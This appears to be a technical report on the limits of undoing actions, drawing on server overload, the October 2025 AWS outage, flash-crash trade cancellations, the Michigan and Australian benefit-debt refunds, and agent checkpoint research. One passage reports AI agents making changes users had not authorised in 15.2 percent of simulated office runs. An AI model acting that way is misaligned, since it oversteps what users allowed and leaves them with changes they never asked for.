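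In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and then retry, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

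With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about 100/10 = 10 seconds. This is longer than the client's 9-second limit, so the client sends the request again before the server answers. Without retries, the server would have cleared 0.5 more requests a second than it received, and the queue would have emptied in about 200 seconds. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the incoming load to 8 requests a second, the simulated server recovered quickly.

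They also calculated how long a full queue would take to return to its usual length. The expected time rose sharply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests. In a system like this, an undo that works while the queue is short can fail a minute later because the queue has grown too long, even though neither the action nor the undo has changed. This may happen well before any log expires.

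Some actions that look harmless make this kind of failure possible. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A *cache*, a store of ready-made answers, handles 90 percent of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. Clearing the cache deletes only copies, but it sends all 3,000 requests a second to the database. That is ten times what the database can handle, and it may then be too slow to refill the cache.

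Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. They include at least 4 of the 15 major outages in the preceding decade at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, although one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers ended the failure by reducing the load directly. Many reports gave few details, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Companies also mostly publish reports on serious outages, so shorter failures are probably missing.

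Trouble can show up in ways other than overload. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial gaming platform where the number of active servers kept going up and down, a problem that someone watching only for slow responses could miss. They trace metastable failures to components that disturb one another as each tries to recover from a disturbance. For retries, they suggest putting original requests ahead of repeated ones, which can prevent the failure without making clients wait longer before they retry.

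### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19, 2025, two copies of an AWS program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. One copy checked that its set of addresses was the newest before it started, but it ran so late that it overwrote a newer set with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving no addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had to correct this by hand. They restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but some other services took much longer to recover.

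| Pacific time | Event | Time since engineers restored the addresses |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's addresses disappear | |
| October 20, 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the addresses | 0 |
| 5:28 AM | EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, can start new ones again | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| 10:36 AM | New virtual servers connect to the network normally | 8 hours 11 minutes |
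| 1:50 PM | EC2 recovers fully | 11 hours 25 minutes |
| October 21, 4:05 AM | Operators restore the last affected Redshift clusters, which customers use to analyse data | 25 hours 40 minutes |

EC2 manages its physical machines through *leases*, which it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases ran out during the fault. When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 AM.

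The rest of the delay had several causes. The program that sends network settings to new virtual servers had a large backlog that took until 10:36 to clear. Meanwhile, another program put new servers into use before their settings arrived. These servers failed some health checks and passed others, so automatic controls repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36. A separate program that reads customers' message queues had also failed. Like the crashed Windows computers, it didn't restart by itself, and engineers restored it at 4:40.

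Some customers also kept getting errors because of the limits engineers had imposed to end the overload. Engineers began relaxing those limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 was running normally by 1:50 PM. A service that works only while its operator turns customers away has not fully recovered, so it is too early to judge an undo until the operator has removed every temporary restriction.

### Commitments that other parties have made

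On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, found that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments before. Some were made at a penny or less, and others at prices as high as $100,000.

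The exchanges decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 PM at prices 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. According to early testimony from the SEC's chair, this affected 286 securities. For each cancelled trade, the shares went back to the seller and the money to the buyer. Cancelling a trade seems to undo it completely only if the buyer did nothing else because of it.

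Traders often *hedge* a purchase by selling a similar security at the same time, so that if the whole market falls, the gain on one roughly cancels the loss on the other. Suppose two similar funds both trade at $40 at 2:40. A few minutes later, a firm buys 1,000 shares of the first at $15. As a hedge, it sells 1,000 borrowed shares of the second at $35, which it will have to buy back later. Both prices then recover to $39.

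| | Both trades stand | The exchange cancels the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought at $15, now worth $39 | Gain of $24,000 | 0 |
| Borrowed shares sold at $35, now costing $39 | Loss of $4,000 | Loss of $4,000 |
| Total | Gain of $20,000 | Loss of $4,000 |

The purchase was 62.5 percent below the earlier price, so the exchange cancels it. The sale was only 12.5 percent below that price, so it stands. The sale no longer hedges anything, and the firm loses another $1,000 for every dollar the price rises before it buys the shares back. The firm wouldn't have made the sale without the purchase, so cancelling the purchase is not sound by the standard of Korth and colleagues.

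During the flash crash, some firms' automated systems paused, and people had to decide whether to resume trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* lists, among the factors they considered, the chance that exchanges would cancel trades, which could leave a firm with only one side of a hedge. That possibility may have discouraged trading, and perhaps made the fall worse, before exchanges cancelled any trades. The size of the effect is hard to judge because traders also worried about faulty data, losses and their risk limits.

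Under the 60 percent rule, a person who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but a person who sold one for $17 did not, because that price was only 57.5 percent lower. FOW notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. The exchanges chose the threshold after the crash, so no trader could have known during it which trades would stand. An operator that expects to cancel some automated actions can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rule and the deadline in advance.

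Commitments cause the same trouble outside financial markets. If a lender's system approves a mortgage by mistake and staff withdraw the approval two days later, the applicant may already have signed a contract to buy a house. The withdrawal restores the lender's position, but the applicant still has to buy the house or pay for breaking the contract. Before relying on an undo, the lender should find out what applicants typically sign after an approval, and how soon.

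### What refunds restored in Michigan and Australia

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide, without human backup, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Government Technology reports that some of the system's decisions were about claims dating back to 2007. The agency stopped people's benefits, took money from their wages and seized their tax refunds.

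The most widely quoted error rate, 93 percent, appears in Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That figure dates from 2016, before the state finished reviewing the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the completed review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

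| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70 percent | 44,100 |

These are counts of cases, and one person could have several. Cases involving an investigator had a much lower error rate, but the agency still reversed almost half of the findings in those cases.

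The review also complicates the choice of baseline. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If MiDAS had decided correctly, many of them would still have owed the overpayment, but not a fraud penalty. Restoration would have put them in that position, rather than treating them as though the agency had never looked at their claims.

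The agency had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state resisted paying anything more for the trouble it had caused. The case lasted years. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any deductions, got final approval on January 29, 2024, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

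The refunds returned money, but for many people the loss of that money had already led to other losses.

| What happened | What repayment restored | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| The agency took wages and tax refunds | The money | The months or years without it |
| People lost homes or went bankrupt | Some money towards starting again | The lost home, and failed credit checks that were still happening in 2024 |
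| People hired lawyers to fight the accusation | Often only enough to cover the fees | Little or nothing for their other losses |
| One man worked 12-hour overtime days to keep up | The money taken from him | The hours he had worked |

Michigan's attorney general acknowledged that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (State of Michigan, 2023).

Sometimes the agency even kept taking money. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that it was still deducting nearly $300 every two weeks from the benefits of a woman it had cleared of fraud, to pay off an alleged debt of almost $2,600. One likely explanation is that the collection process used its own record of the debt, which nobody had updated. Someone who checked only the fraud finding would have concluded that the action had been undone.

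People also had to give notice of a legal claim within six months of the event behind it. Justia's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* explains that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the agency took the money. Someone whose refund the agency seized in March therefore had until September to give notice, even if the agency had not admitted its mistake by then.

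Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error on a larger scale. From 2015 until late 2019, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income those people had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

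In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this kind of averaging was not valid. It later cancelled such debts and refunded about A$750 million to roughly 380,000 people. A class action added A$112 million, including legal costs. A public inquiry then exposed more of what had gone wrong. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons took their own lives after receiving debt demands. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

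The two later Australian sums come to A$587 million, or about 78 cents for every dollar refunded. In Michigan, the settlement was almost as large as the refunds. Settlements result from bargaining, so they don't measure harm precisely. Still, a government that had budgeted only for the refunds would have needed nearly twice as much money.

### What to check after an undo

An assessor who has drawn the effect graph can start by picking out the dependents that act unprompted, such as scheduled programs, retries, automatic payments, contract terms and people with bills to pay. To learn when people and other organisations will act, the assessor has to ask them or read the contracts and letters that set their deadlines.

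The next step is to find the first deadline at which each dependent acts. Suppose the lender wrongly set the late flag on March 1 and cleared it on March 10.

| Dependent | Next deadline after the reset | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sends a second warning after 14 days | March 15 | Whether another letter goes out |
| Staff who call borrowers after 30 days | March 31 | Whether anyone calls |
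| Fee program | April 1 | Whether it charges another $40 |
| Borrower, whose rent is due | April 1 | Whether the payment goes through |
| Program that reviews card limits every 90 days | June 3 | Whether it cuts the limit again |

To prevent any further effects, the undo has to happen before the earliest deadline after the action. In the simulated server, clients acted after 9 seconds. EC2's leases needed renewing every few minutes, which gave engineers little time before the damage spread. The lender had missed its earliest deadlines by March 10, because the first letter and the fee had gone out.

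After the undo, the assessor should watch what the dependents do as well as what the records show. For a server, that means counting requests answered in time, and for a lender it means looking at actual charges, letters and refused purchases. A payment agency can check the amount that reaches a person's bank account, which would have exposed the deductions in Michigan. (Rehearsing a software rollback before release is a separate test.)

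Some of what the assessor sees would have happened anyway, so a comparison with an unaffected group helps. Suppose shops refused 2 percent of the affected borrowers' card purchases before the mistake and 5 percent after the undo. Among similar borrowers whom the lender never marked late, the figure rose from 2 to 3 percent over the same period. The estimated lasting effect is

(5 - 2) - (3 - 2) = 2 percentage points

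The groups have to be similar, which can be hard to achieve. If payments go astray mainly when people pay by cheque, the affected borrowers may be older or poorer than the rest. The comparison group must also be unaffected. Customers who share an overloaded server all get slow answers, even those who had nothing to do with the trigger, so it's better to compare them with customers in another region. CrowdStrike compared its sensors with their state the previous week, which avoids that problem but can't distinguish lasting damage from ordinary variation.

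The minimum time to watch again lasts until the slowest known dependent has acted and its effects have had time to appear. For the lender, that means waiting for the card review on June 3 and then another 30 days for a statement, until July 3. For an overloaded service, it means waiting until the service has handled its next normal peak without temporary limits. Harm to people has no natural end point, so the assessor has to choose a date and list whatever is still unknown by then. Some people MiDAS accused were still failing credit checks about nine years after the agency changed the system.

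A period without new errors doesn't prove that the errors have stopped. Suppose the lender watches 300 corrected accounts until July 3 and none gets another fee. If each account had a 1 percent chance of getting one, the probability of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The lender can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. With 30 accounts, it could rule out only rates above about 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that errors on different accounts are independent, but a yearly program that nobody listed could charge all 300 in December.

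The people harmed most may also be missing from the data. A borrower who moved to another bank after the garage refused the card makes no more purchases that the lender can count. If the lender studies only the accounts still open in July, the affected group will seem less harmed than it was. The lender should instead include every borrower it marked late and record the outcome as unknown for those who have left.

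## Testing the undo before relying on it

An operator can find many of the faults in an undo by rehearsing the action and its undo on copies of the system. Watching the dependents after a real undo can also reveal faults, but only after they have affected real borrowers.

### The round-trip test

In a *round-trip test*, someone performs the action on one of two identical copies, undoes it, and looks for differences between the copies.

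1. Make two identical copies of the system, including its scheduled jobs. Replace each outside service with a stand-in that records everything it receives.
2. Perform the action in the first copy only.
3. Run both copies until every scheduled job has run at least once.
4. Add a *later writer* to both copies. This is anyone who legitimately changes the same state after the action and before the undo.
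5. Undo the action in the first copy.
6. Compare the two copies, including what the stand-ins received.

The second copy goes through the same period without the action, so it shows the state the undo should restore. On a live system, nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, but in a test, running a second copy is enough.

The two copies will differ in some ways even without the action, because each generates its own timestamps and random identifiers. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a simulated set of tools for testing AI agents, leaves both out of its comparison. A tester can find such differences by first running both copies without the action, since the action can't have caused any that appear then.

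The scheduled jobs have to run before the undo because they spread the change. If the tester resets the late flag a second after setting it, only the flag has changed, so the reset works. In practice, nobody notices the flag for nine days, and the jobs run during that time. Moving the copies' clocks forward lets a tester run a month of jobs in an afternoon.

The later writer makes the same request in both copies so that the later work doesn't show up as a difference. If the outcomes still differ, the difference is another effect of the action, as with the bank payment of 120 that went through only because of a mistaken deposit.

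Comparing everything takes more effort than checking only the field the undo was meant to restore, but agents often change other things too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 AI models worked through 201 simulated office tasks and made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8 percent. If an agent performs the undo, a tester who checks only the requested result would miss such changes.

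Suppose the lender tests two ways of undoing the late mark. One resets the flag, and the other restores the whole database from a snapshot taken just before the mark. After the mark, the borrower pays a $300 instalment, and the database records the payment.

| | Starting snapshot | Copy without the late mark | After resetting the flag | After restoring the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late flag | Off | Off | Off | Off |
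| Loan balance | $6,000 | $5,700 | $5,700 | $6,000 |
| Late fees charged | $0 | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| Card limit | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Warning letters sent to the printer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the lender compares the restored database only with the starting snapshot, every value matches and the undo passes, even though it has erased the borrower's $300 payment. The same comparison would fail a correct undo, because the balance should be $5,700 and the snapshot has $6,000. Comparing with the second copy avoids both errors. The test detects the letter only because the stand-in printer kept its own count, which restoring the database didn't change.

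It is worth rerunning the scheduled jobs and comparing again, because a job that kept its own list of late loans could put the mark back.

### Files, code and databases

Waghmare and Sufi, who devised the R0 to R4 scale, tested several undo methods this way, but they checked each result against known text and data instead of running a second copy. Their first experiment concerned an agent that edits a private file. They used four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings, in four situations and under three undo policies, for a total of 48 observations.

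The simplest policy is to restore the whole saved file. A more cautious one is to restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, uses the saved original to identify the agent's changes and removes only those.

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 |
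| Later edit to another paragraph | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| Later edit to the same line | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
| No saved original | Blocked the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Blocked the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Blocked the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |

Restoring the whole file erased the other person's later work in all eight cases that had any. Each time, the restored file matched its starting version exactly. Leaving the file alone protects that work, but it doesn't undo the agent's edit, and someone has to separate the two by hand.

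The next experiment used six tools that let agents work with Git or with SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi tried 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text, and a complete repeat gave the same results.

Git saves each version of a project as a *commit*. A *soft reset* moves the project back one commit without changing the files. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue had rated committing as R1 because this undo exists. The reset worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent committed halfway through a merge of two lines of work, the markers Git uses to track a pending merge were missing after the reset. The files and commit history were as before, so a tester who checked only those would have passed the undo. Without the markers, the user's next commit would not record that the two lines had been joined.

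The reset did worse when another contributor had committed after the agent. It went back one commit, as designed, which removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's, though the contributor's file remained on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the undo, which preserved the later commit.

With SQLite, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. In the simplest case, this restored the database's contents. If the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created for the numbering. That leftover table is probably harmless. But if someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, the undo deleted that row too.

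The database had already committed each update to existing data by the time the tool returned a result, so a rollback command had no effect. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value before the update and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. The table compares these results for cases where another writer changed the row after the agent did.

| Undo | Matched the starting state | Kept the later work |
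|---|---|---|
| Delete the table after someone has added a row | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Check for later rows, find one and stop | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Write back an old value after someone has changed another row | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Try to write back an old value after someone has changed the same row | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Comparing the result with the starting state would pass only the undo in the first row, the only one that destroyed someone's work. It would fail the undo in the third row, which correctly removed the agent's change and kept the other person's.

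One failure in these experiments is enough to disprove a claim that an undo always works. The experiments can't show how often undo methods fail, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims.

### Unsent drafts in three browsers

Agents that use websites often close tabs, and a closed tab may contain text that someone has typed but not sent. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the draft comes back in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and got the same results when they repeated them all. The table shows what came back after someone closed the tab.

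| How the page saved the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Nothing | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Saved for the browser session only | Nothing | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Saved on the computer after every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
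| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | First edit | Whole draft | First edit |
| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

An operator who tested only the plain text box in Firefox would conclude that closing a tab is reversible, but the agent could then close a tab in the same browser and lose a formatted draft. In Chromium and Firefox, drafts saved after every change survived a browser restart but not a restart under a different user profile.

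The differences between browsers are less certain than the differences between editors. Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari in normal desktop windows and the other two browsers without visible windows, so the setup may explain some of the gap. It is safest for an operator to assume that a test of closing tabs holds only for the browser, type of editor and way of reopening that the tester used.

### What a checkpoint can't bring back

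The stand-ins in a round-trip test are necessary because restoring a system doesn't restore anything outside it. Engineers met this problem when they designed systems to survive crashes. Such a system regularly saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of its state from which it can restart. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the example of a printer, which can't take back a printed character. Before a system sends any output, it therefore has to make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is called the *output commit problem*.

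Suppose a system saves a checkpoint at 10:00, makes a payment at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. It restarts with no record of the payment, but the payee has the money. Elnozahy and colleagues call a state consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent by its sender. Engineers can restore consistency by rolling back the recipient too, but only if the recipient is inside the system, which an outside payee is not. Rolling back a recipient may also force its own recipients to roll back, and in the worst case every process returns to its starting state.

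Many AI agents now run on software that saves checkpoints. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such systems. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, some save its files, and others save an entire virtual computer. Wu and colleagues found no general way in any of them to keep a checkpoint consistent with what the agent had already done outside the system.

They then tested whether the order of acting and saving matters. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. In one version the agent acted and then saved its progress, and in the other it saved first. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps and let the software resume from its latest checkpoint. A resumed workflow failed if it repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

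| Outside action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Change to a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If the agent pays before saving a record, an interruption between the two steps leaves a payment with no record, so the agent pays again. If it saves the record first, an interruption leaves a record of a payment that never took place, and the payee gets nothing. An operator can choose which error to risk, but can't eliminate the risk by changing the order.

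The failure rates are high because Wu and colleagues interrupted every workflow at the worst moment. In a separate test, they restored agents from a random checkpoint in 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks. Only 40 runs (2.3 percent) had an outside effect missing from the restored agent's records. But few of those tasks affected anything outside the test environment, so an agent that pays invoices all day would be at greater risk.

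Banks and other services often catch repeated requests by their reference numbers, which works if the sender uses the same number both times. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from before a transfer at a simulated bank. The agent made the transfer again in all 10 trials, while 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates. A conventional program would have resent the same request, but the language model wrote a new one with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a separate transfer. The operator can prevent this by having ordinary software create the number and keep it somewhere the restore doesn't affect.

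Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of related problems, including repeated emails and charges, in all of them. These reports show that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but not how often.

The agent's own records are a poor place to look for duplicates, since the restore has rewritten them. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and, in many of the tests, kept a separate ledger of every effect. After one restore, CrewAI, one of the frameworks, reran a completed step, contrary to its documentation. Its own state could look correct while an outside count showed the duplicate. Another framework, LangGraph, repeated finished work after a crash but not after a pause for a person's approval, so a test that only paused the agent would have missed the problem.

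Restoring only part of an agent's state can leave its files and conversation out of step. Suppose an agent fixes a file, tests it and notes that the test passed. If someone then restores the old file but not the old conversation, the agent may submit the faulty version because the conversation still records a passing test. Wu and colleagues found mismatches between restored parts in 489 of 694 runs on two systems that save files, and in none of the 1,041 runs on the other three.

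*Planarian* (2026) requires a rollback to keep local state, remote state and the agent's context consistent. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with the environment it controls, and reuses logged tool results instead of running the tools again. This avoids repeating some actions, but it can't recall a message that has already reached someone outside that environment.

A partial rollback can also leave later steps relying on a result that has been undone. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that reads an outdated calendar, proposes meeting times and sends invitations for one of them. The software can roll back the calendar step and find better times, but the guests still have invitations for the old time. The paper's system does not roll back a step alone once a later, committed step has used its output. It reruns the whole task instead,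 though someone would still have to cancel the first invitations.

Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and they warn that recovery can cause new damage.

### Restore drills

Backups are an undo that organisations hope never to use, so they can stay broken for a long time before anyone notices. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a well-known case at the company, which hosts software projects. An engineer repairing a standby copy of the main database meant to delete the standby's files, but was connected to the main database by mistake and deleted about 300 gigabytes before stopping the command.

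GitLab had several ways to recover, and they failed for unrelated reasons.

| Way to recover | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| Standby database | Engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily backup | The backup program was for an older version of the database and stopped with an error each time |
| Email alerts about failed backups | The receiving mail server rejected them |
| Snapshots of whole disks | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers, because the other backups seemed sufficient |

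Most of the data survived because an engineer had happened to make a copy for a test about six hours earlier. Moving it back took around 18 hours because it was on slow, cheap disks. GitLab lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts that people had created since the copy. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

A *restore drill* would have exposed the empty backup store on the first attempt. In a drill, staff restore a real backup to a separate machine, check the contents, and record how long the restore took and how much recent work is missing. Those two figures determine whether the undo is useful. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time loses 12 hours of work on average and up to 24. With hourly backups, the average is 30 minutes.

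GitLab now restores its main databases into a new system every day and runs queries on the result. Every hour it also restores a randomly chosen disk of project files and looks for recent changes. Each quarter, staff rehearse a larger failure and compare the recovery time and data loss with their targets.

A restore drill doesn't replace a round-trip test, because restoring a backup, like putting back a whole file, erases everything anyone has done since the copy was made. GitLab accepted that loss because it would otherwise have lost far more, but accepting it to undo a single late mark would be absurd.

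Before reopening the site, engineers also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that new records wouldn't reuse numbers the site might have given out in the lost six hours. Otherwise, an old link to a lost comment could have led to somebody else's new one. A simple comparison would have missed this risk. Testers can usually ignore identifiers, except those that people outside may have kept.

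### Software updates that can go back

The usual way to undo a program update is to reinstall the old version. This can fail even if both versions work properly. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses the data it saves, which the old version can't read.

AWS avoids this by splitting the change into two updates. Suppose the lender's program records whether a loan is late as "yes" or "no", and a new version will record the number of days late instead.

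| Version | Can read | Writes | Can the lender go back one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes or no | Yes or no | |
| Prepare | Both formats | Yes or no | Yes, because no record uses the new format yet |
| Activate | Both formats | Number of days | Yes, because the Prepare version reads both |

The lender can go back one step at any point but not two, because the original version can't read records that store a number of days. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the updates, until it is confident that it won't need the original again. It also checks that every server has the first update before starting the second, because a server without the first update couldn't read the new records. The program has to keep reading the old format until someone has converted every old record.

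AWS uses upgrade-downgrade testing to check that an update can be rolled back. Engineers install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then return them all to the old version, keeping test traffic running throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every background process and batch job to run at least once, for the same reason that a round-trip test includes the scheduled jobs.

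The halfway stage matters because a real update reaches servers gradually, so the old and new versions have to work side by side. In one AWS example, servers signal to each other every 5 seconds and drop the connection if no signal arrives in time. A new version signals every 10 seconds. Each version works well alone, but servers running different versions keep disconnecting from each other. One AWS test environment missed this kind of fault because each service had only one server, and another missed it because engineers updated all the servers at once.

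The order of the undo also matters. When a change affects data that one program writes and another reads, AWS generally updates the readers first. To undo the change, it rolls back the writers first, so that no program receives data it can't read.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test copy has to be disconnected from outside systems, or the test would send real letters. When GitLab copied its database for testing, it removed the settings that send automatic messages to other companies' systems. This made the copy safe, but testers couldn't use it to find out how those systems would respond. The lender's stand-in for a credit bureau has the same weakness. If it applies corrections immediately, the undo passes the test, even though a real bureau may take a month. The test also leaves out the borrower and the banks that bought reports.

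A stand-in is only as accurate as the information used to build it. A stand-in for CrewAI based on its documentation, for example, would never repeat completed work, but the real program does. Comparing the stand-in with the real service on a few harmless requests helps, as does using the service's own test version if it has one. Neither shows how the service behaves when it is overloaded or when a correction conflicts with another company's data.

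The timing of events is harder to test than their order. Waghmare and Sufi always let the later writer finish before the undo began, but in real use someone can change a record after the undo has checked it and before the undo writes to it. The AWS outage of October 2025 began in a similar way. Khan tested one kind of race, in which two processes try to use the same human approval. LangGraph accepted the approval only once when the processes tried in turn, but when processes on two machines tried at the same moment, the approved action ran twice in all 10 repetitions. Tests of any undo that depends on a check should therefore include simultaneous attempts. A database that can check and write in a single step is safer still.

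It is easy to miss that an undo can expire, because testers rarely wait before trying it. Undoing an action after ten minutes doesn't show that it can be undone after nine days, when the log may be gone or the clerk may have lost permission to edit the record. The tester should repeat the test at the end of the operator's claimed undo window. Moving the system clock forward tests the operator's own deadlines but not those of an outside service, such as a card company's deadline for reversing a charge.

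A passing test also covers only the state it measured. Waghmare and Sufi left some of Git's internal records out of their comparison, including commits that no longer belong to any branch. That makes sense for most purposes, but the soft reset could pass their comparison while one of those commits still held a password.

A test result should therefore include the conditions of the test. If the lender builds a full undo for the late mark, it might record that the undo restored the flag, the fee and the card limit on a test copy, 30 days after the mark and with one later payment. It should also record that nobody tested two staff members correcting the loan at once, and that the test used a stand-in for the bureau.

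## Why estimates of reversibility come out too high

Operators can't test every action beforehand, so a person or an AI model often has to judge whether an action could be undone. Overlooking an effect makes the action look more reversible than it is, while overlooking a way to recover makes it look less reversible. If people routinely overestimate reversibility, then they overlook effects much more often than ways to recover.

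### The 0.8 percent estimate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from the traffic of customers who build software on the company's models. A tool call is a single request by an agent to do something such as run code, edit a file or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation that came before it, and judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

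Claude had little information about what happened after each call. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate calls into one session, and it can see little of the systems that customers build around its models. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand. If one of the calls had set a lender's late flag, Claude would have seen a single field change and probably wouldn't have known that four other programs read that field.

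The average also depends on the mix of calls. Nearly half came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. If 0.1 percent of the coding calls and 1.5 percent of the others were irreversible, the average would still be 0.8 percent, but an operator whose agent answers customers' letters would face almost twice that rate. The total also includes calls that change nothing. If nine calls in ten only read information, 8 percent of the calls that changed something would be irreversible.

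Some errors could instead make the figure too high. Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the messages and trades in the sample may have been simulated.

Even an exact figure of 0.8 percent per call would not be the risk for a whole job. If an agent makes 100 calls and each independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is

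1 - 0.992^100 = 0.55, or 55 percent

Real calls aren't independent, because some jobs involve sending messages and others don't. If all the irreversible calls came from a tenth of the jobs, the rate within those jobs would be 8 percent per call, and nearly every one of them would include an irreversible call. About 10 percent of jobs would then be affected instead of 55 percent, although the average rate per call would be the same. An operator can find out which figure is closer to its own by counting irreversible actions per job in its logs.

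About a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue were labeled R4. This is consistent with the 0.8 percent because each tool counts once in the catalogue, however rarely agents use it.

### A second look at the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also reviewed part of their catalogue. Sufi reconsidered 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two payment tools because there was too little evidence about how they worked. In the table, a raised label means Sufi judged the action harder to undo than the draft label implied.

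| Draft class | Tools rated | Raised | Kept | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
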